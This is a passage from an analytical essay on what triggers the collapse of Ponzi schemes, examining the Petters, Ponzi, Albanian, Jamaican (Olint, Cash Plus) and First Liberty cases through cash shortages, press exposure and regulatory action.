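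A cash shortage could make confessing more attractive to someone in her position. Her deal capped her sentence at five years. Suppose she expected 30 years if the scheme came out some other way. Confessing would then reduce her expected prison time only if she thought the chance of exposure was above roughly one in six. She could have put the chance for the coming year well below that while new money was coming in, but probably not once auditors were about to arrive. The deal was also available only while prosecutors knew nothing, so an insider who expected a collapse had good reason to confess before it happened.

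A cash shortage also leaves the operator with less money to pay accomplices to stay silent. After paying the 2007 Christmas bonuses, Petters wrote that they were a mistake he would not repeat "until we're out of this mess." By contrast, Madoff's two programmers balked just after his cash crisis of 2005–06 had passed, when he could afford to pay them more.

Most of the people around Petters responded to the same pressure by keeping quiet. Bell had $152 million in deferred fees he would lose if PCI failed, so he invented the round trips, and in August 2008 he moved $15 million to Switzerland. Frank Vennes, who had earned about $28 million bringing in investors, learned of a possible fraud and told only his lawyer, according to an affidavit quoted in the Star Tribune's *Vennes said to have known of Petters scheme*. White stored incriminating records in his cars in case the scheme collapsed.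 Another fund manager kept soliciting money as the scheme unraveled, which cost 44 victims $130 million, according to a summary of *United States v. Fry* (Colloton, 2015). The shortage seems to have made people with a large stake in the scheme's survival work harder to hide it.

The case therefore supports the claim that a cash shortage can push an insider who already wants out into going to the authorities. It does not show that shortages usually have this effect. Nobody informed on Madoff during his shortage of 2005–06, and insiders warned the SEC about Stanford in 2003, when he had plenty of money. A test would need the dates when many schemes began to pay late, including those that recovered, and the dates when insiders went to the authorities. It seems plausible that shortages make insiders more likely to talk, but without those dates the size of the effect is unknown.

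### Would it have lasted without her?

Petters blamed the government for the collapse. He testified that the raid was unnecessary and that he had been preparing to go to the U.S. attorney himself when it happened, according to MPR News' *Petters says he planned to tell gov't about fraud* (2009). It is hard to believe he planned to turn himself in, since he was discussing escape by boat a week later. But he was partly right to blame the government for the collapse, because PCI had already survived for months without really paying its largest lender, and Bell had every reason to keep extending the notes.

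But Bell could not make his own investors wait any longer, and some of PCI's other lenders wanted cash or an audit. One was already suing. John Marti, one of the prosecutors, later said the scheme was starting to collapse for lack of new investors when the investigation began. His account is more credible because prosecutors do not usually play down their part in ending a fraud. Without Coleman's confession, the scheme would probably have failed within months, and the market crash that began that September would have made new lenders even harder to find.

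The trigger was most likely the cash shortage that began in 2007. No investigator was looking for the fraud, and if PCI had had plenty of cash in 2008, Coleman would probably have kept the secret, as she had for some fourteen years. This judgment is less certain than the one about Madoff because it depends on Coleman's motives, and she might have gone to the authorities even in a good year.

Coleman exposed the fraud by confessing on September 8, though investors learned of it only after the searches sixteen days later. Even if the scheme was doomed, her timing mattered because prosecutors got Petters on tape before he knew he was under investigation, and Lancelot stopped raising money to lend him. The searches stopped the scheme in practice, and the arrest on October 3 and the asset freeze on October 6 ended it legally.

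## Charles Ponzi: press exposure that started the run in 1920

Charles Ponzi was still taking in large sums in Boston in late July 1920, and investors rushed to get their money back only after a newspaper and a prosecutor questioned his business. Two weeks later his main account was overdrawn. In the large frauds of 2008, by contrast, cash ran short before the public learned of the fraud.

### The coupon story

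Ponzi got his idea in August 1919, when a correspondent in Spain sent him an international reply coupon, which the recipient could exchange at a post office for a stamp to mail an answer. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In Ponzi We Trust*, the coupon cost 30 centavos in Spain and could be exchanged for a five-cent stamp in the United States. A treaty fixed that rate, but the peseta had fallen against the dollar, so a buyer could in theory make about 10 percent. Countries with weaker currencies offered more. Ponzi later embellished the story, telling a reporter that a coupon costing about one cent in Spain had bought a six-cent stamp, as American Heritage's *Bubble Bubble No Toil No Trouble* recounts.

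At a gain of 10 percent per trip, it takes five trips to turn $100 into $150. Ponzi usually paid his 90-day notes after 45 days, and the coupons had to cross the Atlantic by ship. He would also have ended up with stamps instead of money. According to Barlevy and Xavier, postal officials refused to give him cash for coupons and warned him that speculating in them was illegal. In April 1920 the officials pressed Italy, France and Romania to suspend coupon sales, and in July they limited how many coupons one person could redeem.

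Ponzi was raising too much money for his coupon story to be true. By late July he had issued notes promising $14.4 million, which would have required about 287 million coupons at five cents each. The Boston Post estimated that he would have needed 160 million and reported that only 27,000 were in circulation, according to the New England Historical Society's *Charles Ponzi, The Financial Idiot Who Drove Boston Money Mad in 1920*. All 27,000 would have bought about $1,350 worth of stamps. A final audit of Ponzi's company found $61 worth of coupons.

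### Inquiries that left him stronger

Postal and legal authorities were looking into Ponzi as early as February 1920. Frank Pope, the state's supervisor of small loans, asked the Boston police to investigate, but the detectives were so impressed that they invested and persuaded other officers to join them. The reference publisher EBSCO describes what may be the same visit, in which two of the three investigators sent by the police commissioner invested. Postal inspectors and prosecutors also called on Ponzi and found nothing illegal. After the collapse, the commissioner said he had heard that some policemen had worked as Ponzi's agents on commission, according to press reports reprinted in *Hanover Trust Company (Boston, MA)*.

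The investigators could easily confirm that Ponzi paid his investors. When they asked how he made the money, he evaded the question or called it a secret. None of them seems to have gone through his accounts or counted the coupons. Ponzi then used their failure to find anything to reassure doubtful customers, and those who heard that detectives had invested after visiting his office had some reason to trust him. It is hard to say how much the inquiries added to his sales, since investors who had collected their 50 percent were also attracting customers. But he was selling about $1 million of notes a week by July 1, so the inquiries can't have put many people off.

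Ponzi's bankers had better evidence than the police, because they could see that the money was staying in their banks instead of going to Europe. In Manchester, New Hampshire, the cashier of the Merchants' National Bank asked to see a coupon at the post office and decided the business "did not look practical." He told his staff not to advise anyone about Ponzi. The bank still accepted $100,000 from Ponzi in June, and in July the cashier traveled to Boston to collect another $150,000.

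Hale (1925) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Cunningham v. Merchants' Nat. Bank* that the bank had grounds for suspicion but did not know that Ponzi was insolvent. Judge Anderson dissented. He pointed out that another Manchester bank had told Ponzi to close his account, and argued that if every bank had done so, the fraud would have been small and brief.

In *Cunningham v. Comm'r of Banks*, Chief Justice Rugg of Massachusetts (1924) found that officers of the Hanover Trust Company, Ponzi's main bank in Boston, believed from July 12 that he was insolvent. At their request, Ponzi moved $1.5 million into a certificate of deposit to protect the bank, which could use the money to cover an overdraft. The officers did not warn the public.

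### The halt of July 26

That month a furniture dealer named Joseph Daniels sued Ponzi for $1 million, claiming a share of the business because of an old debt. The suit had no merit, but it made the Post curious about how Ponzi had become rich so quickly, according to EBSCO's *Ponzi schemes*.

The paper's first big story helped Ponzi. On Saturday, July 24, it ran a front-page feature headlined "DOUBLES THE MONEY WITHIN THREE MONTHS" and put his fortune at $8.5 million. The next day it published a more skeptical article, in which the financial journalist Clarence Barron explained why nobody could trade coupons on the scale Ponzi claimed. On Monday it printed the coupon count. Ponzi told such critics that bankers did not want to share their profits with ordinary depositors.

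By Ponzi's own account, investors waving money stood four abreast in a line from City Hall to his office that Monday morning. He stopped taking their money at noon because he had offered, on the advice of his press agent, William McMasters, to accept no new investments until a government auditor, Edwin Pride, had examined his books. In the meantime, he would pay matured notes in full and refund the original investment on any others.

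The run began almost at once. In three days, withdrawals from Ponzi's account at the Hanover Trust came to $1,765,000, about twice what it had held on Saturday, and he kept the account open by bringing in money from other banks. His investors, unlike most of Stanford's depositors, could withdraw this fast because in April he had begun letting anyone take back their principal at any time.

Ponzi sent coffee and sandwiches out to the crowd, and many people changed their minds while they waited. Speculators he paid bought notes at a discount from nervous investors. Each early refund also reduced his shortfall, because returning $100 released him from a promise to pay $150.

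The panic seemed to be fading by the end of the week, at least in Manchester. Court records show how much the Merchants' National Bank refunded to investors there through Ponzi's local agent.

| Dates | Refunds |
|---|---|
| July 28 | $18,422 |
| July 29–30 | $8,950 |
| July 31–August 2 | $240 |
| August 3–4 | $6,250 |
| August 5 | $94,950 |
| August 6–9 | $69,103 |

On August 2 the Post published an article by McMasters, who had turned against his employer. He called Ponzi "hopelessly insolvent" and estimated that he was at least $2 million short on principal alone, or $4.5 million with the promised interest. McMasters had a financial motive. *Agent Who Halted Ponzi Loses Suit*, a newspaper account of his later testimony, reports him saying that the Post paid him $5,000 and added $1,000 when the story proved correct. But his estimates were sound, since Rugg's figures for August 9 imply shortfalls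 of $2.7 million on principal and $4.8 million with interest.

The article set off what the U.S. Supreme Court called a "wild scramble" in Boston. Manchester investors reacted more slowly, and refunds there jumped only on August 5, when checks from Ponzi's Boston office were rapidly emptying the local account. The lawyer who represented Ponzi in Manchester cashed $15,000 of his own notes that day, and several bank employees got their money out at around the same time. The shrinking balance may have mattered as much as the article in prompting Manchester investors to seek refunds.

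### Press, audit and falling deposits

Accounts differ on what caused the collapse. The U.S. Supreme Court attributed the run to news of the official investigation. The New England Historical Society credits the Post's coupon story, while Barlevy and Xavier credit McMasters's article. Prologue Magazine's *When Ponzi's Bubble Burst* (2010) says the end came when the Post revealed that Ponzi had been in prison, partly for forging checks in Canada.

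The dates rule out some of these explanations. The prison story appeared on August 11, two days after the account ran out of money. McMasters's article revived the run but could not have started it, because the run had begun a week earlier. The remaining explanations are the coupon story and the investigation, which both became news on the same day.

The press coverage and the official action were probably parts of one cause. Rugg wrote that officials acted because of "general publicity, discussion and consequent distrust." The authorities had been making inquiries for months without slowing Ponzi down, and he stopped selling notes two days after he appeared on the Post's front page. The size of his scheme might soon have forced officials to act, but the timing suggests that the Post's coverage made them act sooner.

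Pride did not finish his audit until August 12, so his findings played no part in the run. Ponzi hurt himself much more by refusing new money during the audit. Court records suggest that he had roughly $5 million in late July, against notes promising more than $10 million. The $5 million estimate is based on what he had left on August 9, allowing for refunds and agents' commissions. On his usual schedule, all those notes would have come due by September 9. Without new deposits, he would probably have run out of money by the end of August even if nobody had panicked, so the run brought that date forward by a few weeks.

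There is no sign that deposits were falling before the halt. In the preceding week, Ponzi's balance at the Hanover Trust rose by more than $500,000, although he also moved $1.5 million into the certificate of deposit. Some of the increase may have come from his accounts elsewhere, but the U.S. Supreme Court also found no evidence that holders of unmatured notes were generally trying to cash them before July 26. Exposure by the press and the prosecutor therefore triggered the run, even though Ponzi's account ended up as empty as Madoff's.

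A rival Boston firm, the Old Colony Foreign Exchange Company, suffered a similar run that August. People had rushed to join because it promised to double their money in six months. On August 13 a crowd hurried to get its money back when word spread that federal officers were investigating, according to a report reprinted in *Old Colony Trust Company (Boston, MA)*. Nobody had yet published the firm's debts, but its customers had just watched Ponzi fall, which probably made a rumor more frightening than it would have been in June.

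Investors were sensible to hurry, since Ponzi's money ran out and about 500 people received checks from him that bounced. Some who did get refunds had to return the money later. In 1924, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the bankruptcy trustee could recover refunds made from August 2 onward, because by then the recipients had reason to believe that Ponzi was insolvent.

### The last days

McMasters's article exposed the scheme because it was the first public report that Ponzi could not pay. The legal end came a week later, on Monday, August 9, when creditors filed a bankruptcy petition at 1:40 p.m. Minutes later the state bank commissioner, Joseph Allen, telephoned the Hanover Trust and ordered it to stop paying Ponzi's checks. The bank kept paying them for about an hour, until Allen put the order in writing, and the overdraft reached $441,778. That evening the state's attorney general said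 his inquiries had not confirmed any profits from coupons.

Ponzi still hoped to pass the audit by presenting the Hanover Trust's assets as his own, according to EBSCO. Allen ended that plan by closing the bank on August 11. The next day Pride reported that Ponzi was $3 million short, a figure Pride later raised to $7 million, and Ponzi surrendered. He pleaded guilty to mail fraud that autumn. Estimates of what the remaining investors recovered range from less than 30 to about 37 cents on the dollar.

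### Without the newspaper

The table models a case in which the Post lost interest in July and Ponzi kept selling notes. It assumes that he started with $5 million, owed $10.5 million by September 9, and took in the same amount every week. It also assumes that everyone collected after 45 days, agents kept 10 percent, and Ponzi spent nothing on himself.

| Weekly deposits | Cash on September 9 | Cash runs out |
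|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.3 million | Mid-September |
| $2 million | $6.1 million | Mid-October |
| $3 million | $11.9 million | Late October |

The third row is close to Ponzi's boast of $500,000 a day. No steady flow of deposits, however large, would have kept him paying beyond mid-November, because he kept 90 cents of each dollar and owed $1.50 for it six weeks later. To last a full year, he would have had to raise two-thirds more in each 45-day period than in the one before, reaching more than $200 million in the last period, compared with the $9.6 million he took in over his whole career.

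Many investors reinvested their winnings, which would have delayed the collapse while the debt grew by half every 45 days. Under Artzrouni's fitted model, which allows for reinvestment, Ponzi had about nine months if deposits leveled off. He would therefore probably have failed between September 1920 and the following spring, unless he ran away first or another newspaper did the arithmetic.

Exposure therefore shortened Ponzi's scheme by months, whereas the financial crisis probably shortened Madoff's by years. But at $2 million a week, Ponzi's investors would have handed over another $23 million by mid-October, more than twice what he had raised by the day he stopped.

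## Albania and Jamaica: schemes that ran in public until they could not pay

Charles Ponzi's investors rushed to withdraw within days of reading that his business might be a fraud. Albanians in 1996 and Jamaicans in 2007 heard similar warnings from officials, bankers and newspapers, and many responded by investing more. Most of the schemes in both countries lasted until they ran short of cash.

### Albania's interest-rate race

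The Albanian schemes were probably the largest ever relative to a country's economy. Jarvis's International Monetary Fund study, *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (2000), puts their debts in November 1996 at $1.2 billion, almost half of GDP, but one of its tables lists $1.7 billion, or 64 percent of GDP. *Ponzi Schemes in the Caribbean* (Carvajal, Monroe and colleagues, 2009) gives 79 percent. The companies kept poor records, so none of these figures is precise. Although Albanians called them pyramid schemes, the companies were Ponzi schemes, because depositors earned interest without having to recruit anyone.

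Albania's schemes developed alongside a weak banking system. Three state banks held more than 90 percent of deposits, and a payment from one to another could take over 15 days. Many people preferred to lend to private companies. Some of these companies lent the money on to small businesses, a practice the IMF at first considered useful. Others invested it themselves. The largest of these, VEFA, owned supermarkets, a mine and a cruise ship.

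Some of the companies probably also made money by smuggling oil and other goods into Yugoslavia, which was under United Nations sanctions. The UN suspended the sanctions in December 1995, and a month later the companies raised their interest rates. Jarvis could not tell whether they did so to replace the lost income. If they did, the end of sanctions may have turned businesses that could pay their depositors into Ponzi schemes, though some may have been Ponzi schemes from the start.

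New companies then entered the market and bid rates up further. The table shows the rates some of them offered and what $100 would have grown to if a depositor had reinvested at that rate for a year.

| Date | Company | Interest per month | $100 after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until end of 1995 | Established companies | 4–5% | $160–180 |
| January 1996 | Established companies | 6% | $201 |
| By May | Established companies | 8% | $252 |
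| May | Xhafferi, Populli and Sude | 12–19% | $390–806 |
| July | Kamberi | 10% | $314 |
| September | Populli | Over 30% | Over $2,300 |
| November | Sude | 41% (double in two months) | $6,400 |
| November | Xhafferi | 44% (triple in three months) | $8,100 |

People sold their homes to invest, and so many farmers sold their livestock that one resident compared Tirana, the capital, to a slaughterhouse. Xhafferi alone had about 1.2 million depositors in a country of roughly 3.5 million people. When it failed, it still held about half of what they had paid in. To triple its depositors' money, it would have needed almost 3 million more people to deposit the same average amount, but only about 2.3 million Albanians had not already invested in it.

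### Warnings, a default and a freeze

In September 1995, the governor of Albania's central bank began urging the government to investigate the companies. A law passed in February 1996 allowed only banks to take deposits from the public, but the chief prosecutor decided it did not cover these companies. Several of them helped pay for the ruling party's election campaign that spring. Many people thought the party had rigged the vote, and the government did not want to give the public bad news before local elections in October.

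The IMF warned the president in writing in August, and the World Bank followed in September. In October the finance minister warned the public. Newspapers and the public mostly reacted with hostility, and some accused the IMF of trying to close Albania's most successful firms. In November the prime minister accepted a medal from VEFA to mark its fifth anniversary. The government also kept distinguishing "pure" pyramid schemes from companies with real investments, which implied that VEFA was sound. Private companies' bank deposits, which had grown almost entirely because of the schemes, rose about 30 percent in November.

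On November 19, visiting IMF officials held a press conference to warn the public again, and Sude stopped paying the same day. A shoe-factory worker had started Sude as a lottery, and it had no real investments. The press conference could hardly have emptied its accounts within hours, so Sude probably ran out of money on its own. Theft may have contributed, since most of its deposits had arrived in the previous two months and none of the money was left.

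Sude's default frightened depositors at the other companies much more than the official warnings had. Jarvis writes that new deposits stopped, though this may have taken some weeks, because private companies' bank balances kept rising in December. VEFA and three others cut their rates to 5 percent a month to look more sound, but it did not help. In January 1997 Sude declared bankruptcy, as did Gjallica, one of the companies with real investments. Riots broke out in Vlore, Gjallica's home city, and the remaining companies stopped paying as the violence spread.

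The government froze the bank accounts of Xhafferi and Populli on January 26. The accounts held about $250 million, equal to 10 percent of GDP and roughly half of what the two companies owed. The freeze saved about half of the depositors' money, but it probably shortened the schemes by only weeks, because Xhafferi had offered to triple deposits made in November and those payments would have come due in February. The central bank also limited withdrawals from any one account to about $300,000 a day, but VEFA had more than 80 accounts, so in principle it could still withdraw $24 million a day.

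According to the Tirana Times, The Economist warned in 1996 that when the collapse came, "depositors may not take it quietly." By March 1997 the government had lost control of the south, where people had invested most. It resigned on March 8. Crowds looted armories. VEFA was still advertising on television during the worst of the violence, which killed about 2,000 people.

Sude's default triggered the wider collapse by cutting off the new deposits that every other company needed. Officials had already described the fraud accurately, but most depositors believed them only after Sude failed to pay. At the interest rates of November 1996, none of the newer schemes could plausibly have lasted another year, and the established ones probably could not have either. Sude and Gjallica went bankrupt in January 1997, and the freeze stopped Xhafferi and Populli the same month. Outside administrators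 did not gain full control of the other companies until March 1998, sixteen months after the first default.

### Olint and Cash Plus

By January 2008, at least 21 unlicensed investment schemes were operating in Jamaica. A local research institute estimated that they had taken in the equivalent of 12.5 to 25 percent of GDP from about 50,000 households. The two best known, Olint and Cash Plus, both promised returns of about 10 percent a month.

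David Smith started Olint around 2004 as a private club that supposedly traded foreign currency. He was not trading his members' money, according to *Jamaican citizen pleads guilty to $220 million international Ponzi fraud and money*, an account of his later guilty plea by the US immigration and customs agency ICE. Jamaica's securities regulator, the Financial Services Commission, acted against Olint early, but Smith fought both the regulator and his bank in court.

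| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2006 | The regulator searches Olint's offices and orders it to stop |
| November 2006 | The Supreme Court suspends the order but bars Olint from adding members |
| November 14, 2007 | National Commercial Bank says it will close Olint's accounts |
| December 24, 2007 | The Supreme Court upholds the regulator's order |
| January 11, 2008 | A judge temporarily forbids the bank to close the accounts |
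| February 5, 2008 | The Court of Appeal suspends the regulator's order again |
| April 18, 2008 | A judge refuses to extend the ban on closing the accounts |
| May 2008 | Olint begins missing payments |
| Mid-July 2008 | Police in the Turks and Caicos Islands, where Smith lives, search his home and offices and freeze Olint's assets |
| July 18, 2008 | The Court of Appeal again forbids the bank to close the accounts |

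In 2006 the court barred Olint from taking new members but let existing members add money. New schemes soon began collecting money from the public and passing it to Olint through existing members' accounts. These schemes functioned as feeder funds and largely defeated the ban.

Olint had been failing to pay for about two months before the police search, when ICE says Smith's scheme "effectively ended." SGL Holdings, which collected money for Olint in Grenada, confirmed this in July when it apologized to its customers for two months of missed payments. Even after the search, a police officer told reporters that his team had found nothing incriminating so far, according to The Gleaner's *The week that was* (2008).

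Cash Plus claimed to own hotels, property and telephone businesses. Its founder, Carlos Hill, had served ten years in a US prison for fraud and racketeering. The company took in about $260 million between 2004 and 2007. It paid depositors 10 percent a month and let them withdraw their original deposit after ten months, by which time they had collected the same amount in interest. To meet these promises from new money alone, it needed deposits to grow by about 10 percent a month, or more than triple every year.

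The regulator warned the public in May 2007 that Cash Plus had no license. In November newspapers reported that investors were having trouble withdrawing money, and in December the regulator ordered the company to stop. In January 2008 a court suspended that order but barred Cash Plus from taking new money or paying existing investors. Cash Plus then asked the regulator for permission to pay investors. The regulator asked where the money would come from, and in March the company admitted that it did not have enough to repay investors on March 31 as planned. The Supreme Court appointed a receiver a few days later, and police arrested Hill in April.

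### Losing a bank account

Olint blamed its missed payments on the regulator, the courts and the banks. If the banks did cause its collapse, it is unclear whether that counts as regulation or a liquidity shock.

National Commercial Bank decided to drop Olint partly because of regulation. Central bank guidance on money laundering required it to ask for Olint's audited accounts, which Olint did not provide. But no official ordered the bank to drop Olint. In *National Commercial Bank Jamaica Ltd v. Olint Corp Ltd* (2009), the Privy Council, Jamaica's highest court of appeal, concluded that the bank was worried about its reputation and about being sued for helping a fraud. The court also noted that Olint could have moved to any bank it could persuade that it was not "running a fraudulent scheme." An honest currency trader could have shown its accounts. If losing its bank had destroyed Olint,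 suspicion of fraud would therefore have been a major cause, even though the immediate problem would have been a lack of cash.

National Commercial Bank offered to pay Olint its full balance, so closing the accounts would not have changed the hidden shortfall. It would have made it harder for Olint to collect deposits and pay redemptions, which could cause a liquidity shock, but the effect was probably small. At least one other bank had closed Olint's accounts more than a year before November 2007, and Olint had continued paying. The accounts at National Commercial Bank seem to have still been open in July 2008, when the Court of Appeal ruled that they must stay open.

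Olint was mainly short of money, and no bank could have made up the shortfall. The Jamaica Observer (2010) reported that Olint's liquidator found it had taken in $220 million from 6,000 people and paid out $156 million, with no sign of trading profits. Even with no earnings, Olint should have had $64 million left, but the liquidator could identify only about $14 million in liquid assets.

An ordinary cash shortage in the spring of 2008 therefore most likely triggered Olint's collapse. The ban on new members and the banks' hostility may have brought the shortage forward by some months. This is less certain than in Albania because nobody has published Olint's monthly deposits and redemptions, which would show whether new money fell after the bank's notice. The missed payments exposed the scheme to most members, and the liquidator's report later supplied the proof. The police freeze of July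 2008 legally ended the scheme. A US court sentenced Smith to 30 years in prison in 2011, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Olint boss gets 30 years* (2011).

Official pressure probably mattered more for Cash Plus. Its payment problems, the banks' refusals and the reports of Hill's prison record all became public in November 2007, so their effects are hard to separate. The Gleaner's *Accounts closed* (2007) described an investor whose bank had returned his Cash Plus check as "unclear funds" and told him to reclaim the money from the company. The bank may have refused to deal with Cash Plus, or Cash Plus may have had too little in its account. Investors were already struggling to withdraw money two months before the court's January ban on new deposits, which would have stopped any Ponzi scheme. A cash shortage probably triggered the collapse, and the court order removed any chance of recovery.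 The company's admission in March that it could not pay exposed the scheme, and the receiver's appointment legally ended it.

### Why people stayed

In a November 2007 survey of 400 investors in the Jamaican schemes, most had invested within the past year, after the first raids and when newspapers were already printing allegations that Olint was a Ponzi scheme. Carvajal and colleagues suggest that the raids advertised the schemes, since no criminal charges followed. The survey is weak evidence for this, because any fast-growing scheme has mostly recent investors, but it does show that public suspicion did not keep people away.

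Some people trusted the schemes more than the people criticizing them. In January 2007 a business newspaper named Smith its personality of the year. *Perils of Ponzis* (Monroe, Carvajal and Pattillo, 2010) recounts that a junior minister called the raid on Olint a "Gestapo-like invasion". When the banks began closing accounts that November, one Cash Plus investor put in another J$2 million and told The Gleaner that he would never return his money to the banks, even if the company crashed. Radio Jamaica's *Irate Cash Plus investors storm NCB branch* (2008) reports that investors took their anger out on National Commercial Bank after it won a court ruling against Cash Plus. In 2010, some Olint members still believed their money was intact.

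This anger gives governments a reason to hesitate before closing a large scheme. The regulator may get the blame for the losses, and the operator can say that he would have paid everyone if the authorities had left him alone. Smith and Ponzi's other successors could argue this more easily if they had not yet missed a payment.

Many Albanians thought the companies had criminal income or government support, and wrongly expected one or the other to keep funding the interest payments. A depositor could also expect the scheme to collapse and still hope to withdraw their money first.

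Sadiraj and Schram (2018), in *Inside information in Ponzi schemes*, tested this kind of gamble. They recruited 224 students in Amsterdam and divided them into groups of 12 or 16. Each group had an investment fund that started with an amount of real money drawn at random from a known range. Each student could invest a fixed stake, collect interest of 10 or 20 percent every period, and withdraw the stake at any time, but could not invest again after withdrawing. Once interest payments had used up the real money, further interest came out of the students' own stakes. The fund went bankrupt when it could not cover withdrawals and interest.

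Everyone knew these rules, but only the insiders knew how much real money there was. In some groups one student was an insider, and in others half of them were. The insiders chose first in each period, and the others learned how many had left only after it ended. This gave the insiders a head start like the one some Albanian officials supposedly had.

All 128 funds went bankrupt. Students declined to join in the first period only twice out of 1,792 chances. Some withdrew as soon as the real money might have run out, but many stayed even when they could be certain that it had. In groups where half were insiders, the others became much more likely to leave after insiders did. In groups with only one insider, the main test found no clear effect but was too weak to rule one out, and a second analysis did find an effect.

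The instructions told the students how the fund would pay them, which was a clearer warning than anyone in Albania or Jamaica received, but almost all of them joined. Many then based their decisions on what the insiders did. The students earned only about $17 each, and no operator was stealing from the fund, so the experiment cannot show how quickly people would abandon a real scheme. But it is consistent with what happened in Albania, where the people who seemed best informed were attending the companies' parties, and depositors ignored a minister's warning and reacted only after a default.

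Smith and the Albanian operators could survive accusations of fraud as long as they kept paying investors and no authority stopped them, whereas Madoff had to keep anyone from discovering that his trades were fictitious. Albanian and Jamaican officials were in some ways more open than the SEC, which suspected Stanford for years without telling his customers. But when officials warned the public without freezing the schemes' funds, investors had to choose between a regulator's opinion and their own experience of being paid.

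Warnings can work better before a scheme has satisfied customers. In April 2006 Olint told its clients that the government of St. Kitts and Nevis had authorized it to do business there. The country's regulator posted a notice on its website denying this, and Monroe and colleagues think the notice kept Olint from becoming established there. Jamaica's regulator had ordered Olint to stop a month earlier, after Olint had operated in Jamaica for about two years.

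## First Liberty and other recent failures, 2022 to 2026

Madoff and Stanford both ran short of money during a global financial crisis, so neither case shows whether a large scheme can fail without one. First Liberty Building and Loan, a lender in Newnan, Georgia, stopped paying its investors in June 2025, when the United States was in neither a recession nor a banking crisis. Its founder, Brant Frost IV, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in May 2026. *First Liberty founder Brant Frost IV sentenced to 15 years in prison* (Sicurella and Yamanouchi, 2026) reports that he admitted under oath to repaying earlier investors with new investors' money while hiding the company's growing problems. In October a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison and ordered him to repay more than $76 million.

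Most reports call First Liberty a $140 million scheme, which is the total the SEC alleged the company raised from about 300 investors. Frost settled the SEC's lawsuit without admitting or denying that allegation. Investors lost $76 million.

### A lender with real loans

Frost founded First Liberty in 1993. It was not a bank, had no federal deposit insurance and was not regulated by Georgia's banking department (Bluestein and Trubey, 2025, *First Liberty Building & Loan, with ties to GOP activists, being investigated*). It made bridge loans, which fund a business until it can get cheaper long-term credit. For First Liberty's borrowers, that credit was often a loan backed by the federal Small Business Administration.

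According to the SEC's *Edwin Brant Frost IV and First Liberty Building & Loan LLC* (2025), First Liberty began raising money from investors in about 2014. It sold loan participation agreements, which gave an investor a share of a single loan, and promissory notes, which were loans to First Liberty itself. The participations offered 14 to 18 percent a year and the notes 8 to 13 percent, according to Gerut's *Banker accused in $140 million Ponzi scheme bought a Patek Philippe watch* (2025).

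These returns left little room for bad loans. Amy (2025), in *SEC says prominent Georgia Republican bank boss defrauded 300 investors*, described an arrangement in which borrowers paid 18 percent and investors received 16, so First Liberty kept $2 a year for every $100 it lent. If borrowers stopped paying interest on more than a ninth of the money, the remaining interest would not cover the returns investors expected. If one borrower repaid nothing, First Liberty would need a year's margin on fifty good loans of the same size to make up the loss. The notes, at 13 percent, were safer for the company, which could lose the interest on about a quarter of its loans and still pay investors.

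Far more than a quarter of the loans went bad, and Amy reported that as many as 90 percent of the borrowers defaulted. S. Gregory Hays, the court-appointed receiver, found about 60 loans on the books, none with payments up to date (Hays (2025), in *First Quarterly Report of Receiver*). Between 2019 and 2021, First Liberty made four loans totaling $6.45 million to Curepoint, a company that was in bankruptcy by 2022. Hays expected to recover about $216,000 from that bankruptcy, or 3 cents per dollar lent, though he could still pursue the people who had guaranteed the loans.

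An honest lender could have survived some of this. Participation holders owned shares of specific loans, so First Liberty could have told them that their borrower had defaulted and the loss was theirs. Instead it told investors that it had never had a defaulted loan, and kept paying them interest. Hays found that First Liberty had pooled everyone's money, lent from the pool, and used it to pay investors interest on loans that no longer earned any.

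This turned ordinary lending losses into a hidden shortfall that kept growing. If a borrower defaulted on a $1 million loan and First Liberty kept paying 16 percent to the investors who funded it, they would receive $160,000 a year out of other people's deposits and still be owed the $1 million. Madoff could credit most of his false profits on paper, but First Liberty had to pay cash every month.

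Prosecutors said that by 2021 the company no longer earned enough to pay its investors (Department of Justice, *Newnan Businessman Sentenced for over $76 Million Ponzi Scheme*, 2026). The SEC dated the start of the Ponzi scheme to the same time and alleged that about 80 percent of payments to investors by then came from new investors' money. The other 20 percent presumably came from borrowers who were still paying. Frost therefore seems to fit Langevoort's description of an operator who starts with a real business and begins paying old investors with new money when it fails.

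Frost also took money for himself, but that explains only part of the loss. Prosecutors put his personal spending and political donations at more than $5 million, according to *Day of reckoning comes for financier who fleeced the flock* (Torpy, 2026). The SEC alleged that he, his family and his other companies received over $19 million, which is a quarter of what investors lost.

### The last months

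In 2024 First Liberty began selling its notes to the general public through its website, podcasts and conservative radio shows. Until then it had relied more on friends, family and political contacts, and Frost may have been running out of people he knew to sell to.

The falling sales of a financial adviser who steered clients to First Liberty for a commission are one sign that its older sources of money were shrinking. According to the Georgia Commissioner of Securities' *Emergency Order to Cease and Desist All Violations of Georgia Securities Act* (2026), his yearly sales peaked at $1.8 million in 2022, fell to $1.25 million in 2024, and came to only $375,000 in the first half of 2025. But he brought in less than 5 percent of the $140 million, and money from radio listeners may have more than replaced his lost sales. The company's total monthly deposits would show whether new money was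 falling overall, but they are not public.

First Liberty was also still making real loans. In April 2025 it lent $2 million to a company buying a property in Athens, Georgia. On May 30 it had $2.67 million in cash, according to the SEC. Torpy reported that Gary Brodie, a 74-year-old investor, put in another $700,000 that same day.

First Liberty's $2.67 million in cash would have lasted roughly two to four months without new deposits, and less if any investors had asked for their principal back. This estimate assumes that the company owed investors $76 million in principal. Interest at 8 to 18 percent would then have cost between $0.5 million and $1.1 million a month, on top of $120,000 for payroll. The company probably owed more than $76 million, because the court's figure for losses is likely to leave out money that investors had already received.

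### Was anyone looking before payments stopped?

On June 27, 2025, First Liberty announced on its website that it had suspended all interest payments indefinitely. There is no sign that it had been paying late. One man who invested $200,000 in April and $75,000 in May told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2025) that he had received two interest checks and was expecting the next on the first of the month.

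Georgia's securities regulator first learned of First Liberty on July 1, after the collapse had made the news, and opened an investigation the same day. By then the company had been selling investments for about eleven years and advertising them on the radio for at least six months. A state spokesman told the Associated Press that anyone issuing promissory notes like First Liberty's was supposed to register with state securities officials.

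Federal officials, however, were probably already looking into First Liberty. The Citizen's *First Liberty Building and Loan collapses* quotes the June 27 notice, in which the company announced that it was "cooperating with federal authorities" to wind up its business. The company had evidently been in touch with them before that day, though it did not identify them or explain who had approached whom.

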